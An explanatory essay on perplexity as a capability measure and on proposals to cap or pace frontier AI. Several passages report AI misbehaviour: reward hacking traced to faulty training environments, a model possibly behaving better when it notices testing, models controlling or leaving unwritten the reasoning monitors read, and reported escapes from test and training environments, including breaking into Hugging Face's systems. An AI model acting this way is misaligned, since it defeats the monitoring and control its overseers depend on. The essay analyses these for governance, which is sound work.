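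This reply shows that human performance doesn't have to define the scale. We still have to choose a frame, as the differences between the three reference machines show. Using a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B would at least keep that choice fixed, so an item's difficulty in bits would be the same in ten years, but it would also freeze the concepts used to measure difficulty. The movements of the planets looked irregular until astronomers described them with ellipses. Similarly, a system with concepts that human texts lack might find a 300-bit series obvious.

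## Text prediction error: OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

C-test ONE uses a language model's predictions to calculate how many bits it takes to describe a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic use almost the same arithmetic to measure the models themselves. They give a model text it has never seen and check how much probability it assigned to each token that came next. Laboratories rarely publish the results. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use the measure for shared safety standards. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's figures and three objections to basing a limit on such figures.

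Text prediction error can be measured without writing exam questions or marking answers. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

### From probabilities to one number

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator looks up what probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Averaging the errors over all tokens gives the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Here it is with invented probabilities:

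| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.0 |
| like | 40% | 0.9 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.9 |
| **Average** | | **2.6** |

A lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. Raising *e* to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, or a perplexity of 2.7. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's perplexity is 2.1.

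The unit is the nat, which is the bit's equivalent for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. Prediction error in nats corresponds to compressed file size, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. If sender and receiver both have the model, the sender only has to transmit what the model couldn't predict, and less probable tokens take more bits, as in C-test ONE. A million tokens of OpenAI's test text would fit into about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 137 with GPT-6.2 Astra. File size is a ratio scale, so we can say that Astra's file is about a quarter smaller, but this doesn't mean that Astra is a quarter more capable.

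### Why the tokens matter

Suppose two models predict the same passage, each with a total error of 200 nats. One splits the passage into 200 tokens, so its error is 1.0 nats per token. The other splits it into 250 shorter tokens, so its error is 0.8. The models predicted the passage equally well, but a rule against models with an error below 0.9 nats per token would ban only the second.

Dividing by something that doesn't depend on the model solves this problem. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models score 0.2 nats per character. Evaluators often divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. In ordinary English, one character takes one byte.

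On the day OpenAI's figures came out, Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI researchers quickly replied that the adjustment wasn't hard and that they hadn't made a specific proposal.

Adjusting for token length is right, but it isn't enough, because the error also depends on the text. OpenAI's best released model scores 0.761 and Anthropic's scores 0.237. For token length alone to explain that gap, Anthropic's tokens would have to be less than a third as long as OpenAI's, so the test texts presumably differ too. OpenAI took its text from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to share with a competitor. A common measure would need a neutral text that no developer had trained on. Until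 then, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, advises readers to compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

The shape of even one company's curve may depend on how text is split into tokens. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not adjust for the change. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be 0.86 in the old tokens, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 rather than a near tie.

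### Pachocki's case for the measure

Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques, though they may look like separate methods for particular skills, merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki calls progress on compression "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge".

Learning to predict human writing could take a model beyond human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has seen only the product would have to factor it to predict the primes. The scale therefore need not stop at the level of the people who wrote the text.

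*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of both posts, reports that Pachocki also has practical reasons for using prediction error. This single number covers a broad range of capabilities and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It could give early warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that may bring its own risks.

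GPT-4's text prediction error was about 0.91. OpenAI has since achieved an error below 0.8. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that, according to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model from November is at 0.732.

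Mowshowitz lists three weaknesses that Pachocki admits. The result depends on arbitrary choices of text and tokens, nobody knows the lowest possible error, and the measure may be too far removed from what models do in practice.

### Did progress in prediction speed up in 2026?

OpenAI's curve bends sharply in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to each side of the bend. The error fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

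The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement, partly because the test text is code. If OpenAI has been putting more code into its training data, its models would get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. OpenAI also concedes that the test text is small.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against the first worry. He measured the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main finding about progress (discussed below) hardly changed with the kind of text used. But OpenAI's models weren't among the 19, so OpenAI could still have shifted towards code more than others did.

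The bend may also be real without progress in general accelerating. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve steepens because OpenAI was catching up on postponed work.

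Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, help distinguish between these explanations. The index scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, not the published one.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9, 140.5 |
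| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, and it may well have bent during the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, for which the table has no figures. But the table shows nothing close to a sevenfold acceleration. If every laboratory had found a much faster way to improve, Anthropic's curve should show it too,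 so gw's explanation probably accounts for a good part of the bend in OpenAI's curve.

### What the loss leaves out

Companies measure the loss on the base model, after pretraining but before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems, write code and follow instructions. What the model learns in this later training therefore doesn't affect the loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce the loss either, though it lets a model write out intermediate steps before answering.

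Kaplan's first objection is that this leaves out much of what makes models capable. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as reported by 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 index points apart but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Across the three Claude Sonnet models, the index score rose by more than 10 points while loss stayed at 0.279.

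The index may exaggerate these gains if, as Lewis suspects, it is skewed towards the skills that reinforcement learning improves. But the loss could still be a good measure of finished models only if the index also ranked them in the wrong order, and few people who have used GPT-4o and o3 would dispute that o3 is stronger.

The index gain for a given drop in loss also varies between models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Anthropic's unreleased August model had a loss 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's but scored only 1.2 points higher.

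METR ran into the same problem because the bend in OpenAI's loss has no counterpart of similar size in the Epoch index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers think the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A new model could then start from better predictions but gain less than its predecessors from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

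Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 would have improved if their loss had stayed the same. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on better text prediction.

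Ivanov concludes that limiting the loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because his models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more money and researchers into everything else, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up.

### How to look worse at little cost

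Developers normally have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do. A limit on capability reverses this for developers close to the limit, who benefit from looking less capable. Kaplan warns that a laboratory can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model.

In principle, a developer could easily raise a model's text prediction error without making it less capable. As an extreme example, suppose a developer changed a model so that it always gave 10% of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs, and scaled down all other probabilities to match. The error on every real token would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. OpenAI's unreleased November model would go from 0.732 to 0.837 and appear worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. Removing the meaningless token from the list of options would restore the original model exactly. Ivanov gives a simpler example of a model that never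 outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable.

An auditor would notice tricks like these. The methods that 机器之心 lists from Kaplan's post are harder to object to, because they look like ordinary engineering. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, towards the end of pretraining, and they could change how they do this. They could add training goals besides predicting the next token, or switch to methods such as text diffusion that don't use this error. They could also do nothing when the test text is formatted differently from their training data. None of these choices would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

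Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a high loss does the developer almost no harm. But to get a lower score on the Epoch index, a company would have to make its product worse or deliberately misreport results, and auditors are more likely to catch misreporting.

Davidmanheim thinks a base model's perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but grants that sabotaging performance on a particular text would be trivial. The claim is convincing when developers want their models to look more capable, since there is no obvious way to predict a secret text well without being good at prediction. But a capability limit has to withstand developers making their models look less capable, and perplexity is weak against that kind of manipulation.

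### Would a limit on the loss make models less safe?

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They could combine a small, cheap base model with very intensive reinforcement learning. They could also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training amplifies the mistake, and the model learns to maximise its score. Anthropic has traced some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. Kaplan also argues that stronger base models generalise better from the training meant to align them. He compares four models given the same later training. In an automated audit,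 their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its good result may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Mowshowitz thinks Kaplan takes the audit scores too seriously, although he agrees that more reinforcement learning makes alignment worse. The comparison also addresses only half of the objection, because it varies the strength of the base model and keeps the later training roughly constant, while a limit on the loss would keep the base model's strength roughly constant and vary the later training. Researchers could test the other half by giving one base model ordinary and then much heavier reinforcement learning, and auditing both versions.

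OpenAI's researchers found that, as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan concedes all this but replies that the models used as monitors will improve along with the models they watch. That is plausible for monitors that read actions, but less plausible for monitoring reasoning that a model never writes down, because even an excellent monitor would have nothing to read.

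### What an average can hide

A model can have a low average error and still get the important part wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones.

Suppose the model copies a long string of zeros perfectly. Now change the last digit to 1. For a wide class of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, one changed digit in a long enough string hardly affects the predictions. The model therefore writes zeros to the end and gets the last digit wrong. If it gave the correct digit a probability of one in 1,000, the error on that digit is 6.9 nats, but the average falls as the string gets longer:

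| Length of the string | Log-perplexity | Is the copy correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 0.69 | No |
| 1,000 digits | 0.007 | No |
| 100,000 digits | 0.00007 | No |

The short strings only illustrate the arithmetic, because the proof applies to strings above some length that depends on the model. The proof assumes that the model always chooses the more likely digit and gives every digit a probability above zero. Veličković and colleagues saw the expected pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

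Loss also mixes accuracy with confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. For example, a model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always puts 80% on its answer has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A model that answers 88% correctly but always puts 99% on its answer has a worse log-perplexity, 0.56, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

The companies' figures still have some value, because they are averages over ordinary code and not over strings chosen to cause trouble. But small differences are hard to interpret. A difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The better model may have given every token a very slightly higher probability, which nobody would notice. Or it may have raised two tokens from a probability of under 1% to near certainty, which would matter a great deal if those tokens decide whether a program works.

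### Can anyone say what happens at 0.70?

At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months, by March 2027. At its earlier pace, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and two and a half to reach 0.68. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities in this range, but he doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today".

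The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* quotes an earlier version of this complaint, that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", a standard test text. Researchers can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, and Kaplan values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But so far people have linked a value to particular abilities only after a model has reached it, as OpenAI did with 0.76 and groundbreaking mathematics.

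The lowest possible error is unknown as well, though it is certainly above zero. If a program contains a random key of 32 characters, each one of 16 possible symbols, no amount of intelligence can get the error on that key below 89 nats on average. How much of the remaining error is of this kind makes a large difference to how far OpenAI has come:

| If the minimum were | GPT-4's avoidable error | GPT-6.2 Astra's avoidable error | Share removed since GPT-4 |
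|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% |

In the last case, most of the range that Pachocki is concerned about would be unreachable. But the minimum error for predicting this text isn't a natural limit on capability, because even a model close to that minimum might have a lot left to learn. Someone who writes software rarely needs a difficult mathematical insight, so a model could lack all such insights and have a prediction error only a few thousandths of a nat per token higher.

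### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan still favors using the loss, which he considers a far better measure than total training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Current law relies on training compute, and California's and New York's laws for frontier models apply above 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that were the most capable at the time. Algorithms have improved so fast that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run.

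According to 机器之心, he proposes using the loss as an early warning alongside other measures. After reinforcement learning, developers would measure general capability with something like the Epoch index and test internally whether the model can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved in it.

Using several measures together covers gains that the loss misses, and a developer would find it harder to manipulate them all. But the Epoch index still needs benchmarks that the best models haven't solved, and a research speed-up still depends on the laboratory as well as the model. The measures can also disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3, so developers would have to decide in advance whether to stop when a model crosses one limit or only when it crosses all of them.

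## Proposals to cap AI capability in general

On 30 November 2026, eight days after Pachocki proposed common limits based on text prediction error, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out a broader plan in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call human control a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

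In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the plan's title, Downes (2026) quotes the plan's two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

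Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an outside body could refuse permission for the next step, because a developer without adequate safeguards would then have to stop. But if each company judges its own safeguards, the plan is little more than a set of capability thresholds, which developers may cross once they consider themselves ready.

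Measuring capability "relative to people" also requires a scale with a human reference point, and text prediction error, the measure OpenAI suggests, has none. If people became more capable, no model's error would change, so someone would have to decide how many hundredths of a nat corresponded to the improvement. Google DeepMind's percentiles have a human reference point, but they stop at the level of the best human, where these limits would begin.

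The plan is a change of mind for Altman and Brockman, who wrote with Sutskever in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Altman and Brockman would now rather never build it than lose control of it. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers expressed similar views in October at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. They said the world may have to limit how intelligent AI becomes, but gave few details. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. It could mean a limit on measured capability, computing power, the speed of research or the use of new models.

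### A maximum score

The most direct cap is a maximum score on a capability scale. Outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models to enforce it, because the strongest models are often not public. Developers near the limit could make their models look worse than they are, a risk Kaplan raises about measuring text prediction error.

Developers also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's best model scored 181.8 in September 2026 and 186.3 in November. Under a cap of 184, Anthropic would have had to test the November model repeatedly during training and stop before it passed the cap. Progress can also be too fast for occasional inspections. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem* that Go programs took about a year to progress from never winning a match against the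 weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Annual inspections could have missed that whole transition.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers train no models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, and harder to game than a rule that lets developers proceed once they have written a viable argument that their model is safe. But they prefer other ways of slowing AI down.

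In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap on models leaves developers free to keep improving their methods. If better methods triple what developers can get out of the same computing power each year, then after a two-year cap a developer could train a model as if it had nine times the computing power, and two years of progress would arrive in a single training run. Stein-Perlman expects the cap would probably end suddenly if China stole the methods in the meantime. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for research, and his second choice is a delay before they can use new models.

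This is a serious problem for any cap that is meant to be temporary. But if someone discovered how to train a dangerous model with little computing power, a maximum score would still prohibit it, while a limit on computing power might not.

### The size of a training run

A common rule of thumb for training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of training tokens, and the result by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need

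6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Compute is measured on a ratio scale, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training. For example, 10,000 chips that each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 70 days. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, it is useful as an early warning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has observed yet, and a rule based on compute can apply before anyone has tested for those abilities.

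Existing laws use compute to decide which models' developers have extra duties. *Compute (AI Capabilities)* gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26. Neither law bans developers from exceeding its threshold. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that would ban developers from exceeding a compute threshold.

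| Rule | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents |

The model in the example would bring duties in the EU and none under SB 53, and it would be illegal under MIRI's draft.

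Regulators can't see the number of operations from outside, so they have to trust the developer's records or monitor the chips. MIRI's draft relies on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The supply chain makes tracking easier because one company, TSMC, makes 92% of advanced chips, according to *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, and another, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find.

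Developers can get around a compute cap mainly by getting more out of each operation. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under MIRI's limit in just over four years. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models already used fewer than 10^26 operations. A cap therefore has to be lowered over time or combined with limits on research, and MIRI's draft restricts some research. Developers can also improve a finished model without a larger training run by giving it better tools or more compute for each answer.

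### Computing power for research

Stein-Perlman's preferred compute cap has nothing to do with the size of a single training run. It limits how much of a company's total computing power goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Companies would regularly report how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify the reports. Governments or the companies themselves could then limit the share for capabilities research, which includes training. The proposal illustrates this with an example company:

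| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The unit is the GPU-hour, an hour's work by one AI chip, adjusted for the type of chip. A database would record the user, model, data and GPU-hours for each job. An auditor would then decide which jobs count as capabilities research. This is difficult because an experiment on why a model ignores instructions may also show how to make it more useful.

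Companies could mislabel jobs or run them on chips they hadn't reported. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much as it was allowed.

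Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. The delay is limited partly because the cap is a percentage, so the research compute it allows grows with the company's total. A company that cut its research share from 66% to 15% would have less than a quarter of its previous research compute, but if its total computing power doubled every year, it would regain the previous amount in just over two years. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

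AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving the leading models, including unreleased ones. For example, companies could be required to use all their computing power to run finished models. This simpler rule would be easier to check because auditors would not have to distinguish one kind of research from another.

California legislators introduced SB 27 in early December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that from April 2027 the bill would limit the share of computing power that very large developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. A developer is very large if it spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.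 Unlike the duties in SB 53, this would be a cap, although it would apply to a company's research as a whole and wouldn't forbid any particular model.

### The pace of research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that developers must slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and added that progress would still seem fast. Slowing down this way postpones every level of capability without ruling any out. If a company would reach some level in six months, halving its speed would give everyone else a year to prepare.

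Enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development requires a way to measure that pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much of a lab's AI research is performed by AI, how well people oversee the lab's AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so a regulator could hardly rely on it alone. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

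METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, shows what outsiders can learn about an AI company's progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

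However, the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If a law had limited developers to 1.5 times their earlier pace, regulators couldn't have told from these figures whether Anthropic was breaking it. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that equal steps on the benchmark scale are equal amounts of progress, which is the weakness Lewis found in the Epoch index.

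A company could make its progress look slower by keeping its best models out of the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including more of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Using only public models, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at the old rate.

Access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result either. Anthropic invited the assessment and had the right to redact it, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern for a policy meant to slow everyone down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating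 AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold for research speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

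A similar disagreement came up over Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements would matter much more if crossing a threshold required a company to stop.

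### A delay before new models are put to work

Governments could also let companies train any model but make them wait before using it. Delaying only the public release would do little to slow research, because the company could still use the new model to build the next one. So most proposals focus on use inside the company.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a lag from a freeze. Under a six-month lag, a company may use only models that are at least six months old for AI research, or newer ones that are no more capable. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability, however old. A lag therefore needs only a calendar, while a freeze needs a capability scale.

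METR's time horizon gives a rough estimate of the effect of a six-month lag. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models from six months ago have horizons about a third as long as today's. Researchers would have to work with assistants that could handle a two-day task instead of a six-day one. But the assistants would keep improving at the same rate, so the lag would not stop research from accelerating.

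elifland and romeo consider research compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, because the cap would slow research immediately and the lag or freeze would have more effect in the long run. SB 27 does combine a cap with a lag. For a set period after the last change to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the developer could keep training it, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

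To verify a delay, auditors have to know which model is running on which chips and for what purpose. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delays, like research caps, need verified compute reports. Without them, a company could run its newest model on chips that nobody monitors, or train an older model on the newest one's answers and so use much of the new capability under the older model's name.

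The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. This would prevent a company from gaining a secret lead. Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be too perverse, because a company eager to use a model internally would have a strong reason to release it early, even if outsiders could misuse it.

### Why cap AI at all?

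The usual argument for a general cap has three premises:

1. People's control over AI weakens as AI becomes more capable.
2. Losing control could be irreversible.
3. No developer can stop alone.

There is some evidence that control over AI models is weakening. According to a University of Sydney article, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable as models improve, and he expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

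These incidents show that control can fail, but not that every gain in capability weakens it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices. Whether people lose control of a model depends, for example, on how carefully developers train it and how well they can look inside it. The premise is more convincing if it is limited to cases where capability grows faster than the methods of control. That version justifies a limit that rises as those methods improve, like the one Altman and Brockman propose, but not a permanent ban.

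Irreversibility matters because developers normally learn from mistakes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 for fear of its effects on society. The worry was misplaced, and it led OpenAI to release systems gradually and learn from the results. This also counts against today's warnings, since people were wrong about where the danger began. But gradual release works only if society can recover from whatever goes wrong. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for MIRI, believe that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Someone who finds this much too pessimistic may still accept the premise, because it requires only a substantial chance of a loss that people couldn't undo.

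The third premise is that a company can stop alone for a while but has reason to fear that a less careful rival will take the lead. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules. Newton adds that countries can't impose such restrictions alone either, and that the current US government actively opposes them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a leader may benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. Newton sees a similar danger in exempting AI companies from competition law so that they can cooperate on safety, because the exemption might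 help the largest ones consolidate their power.

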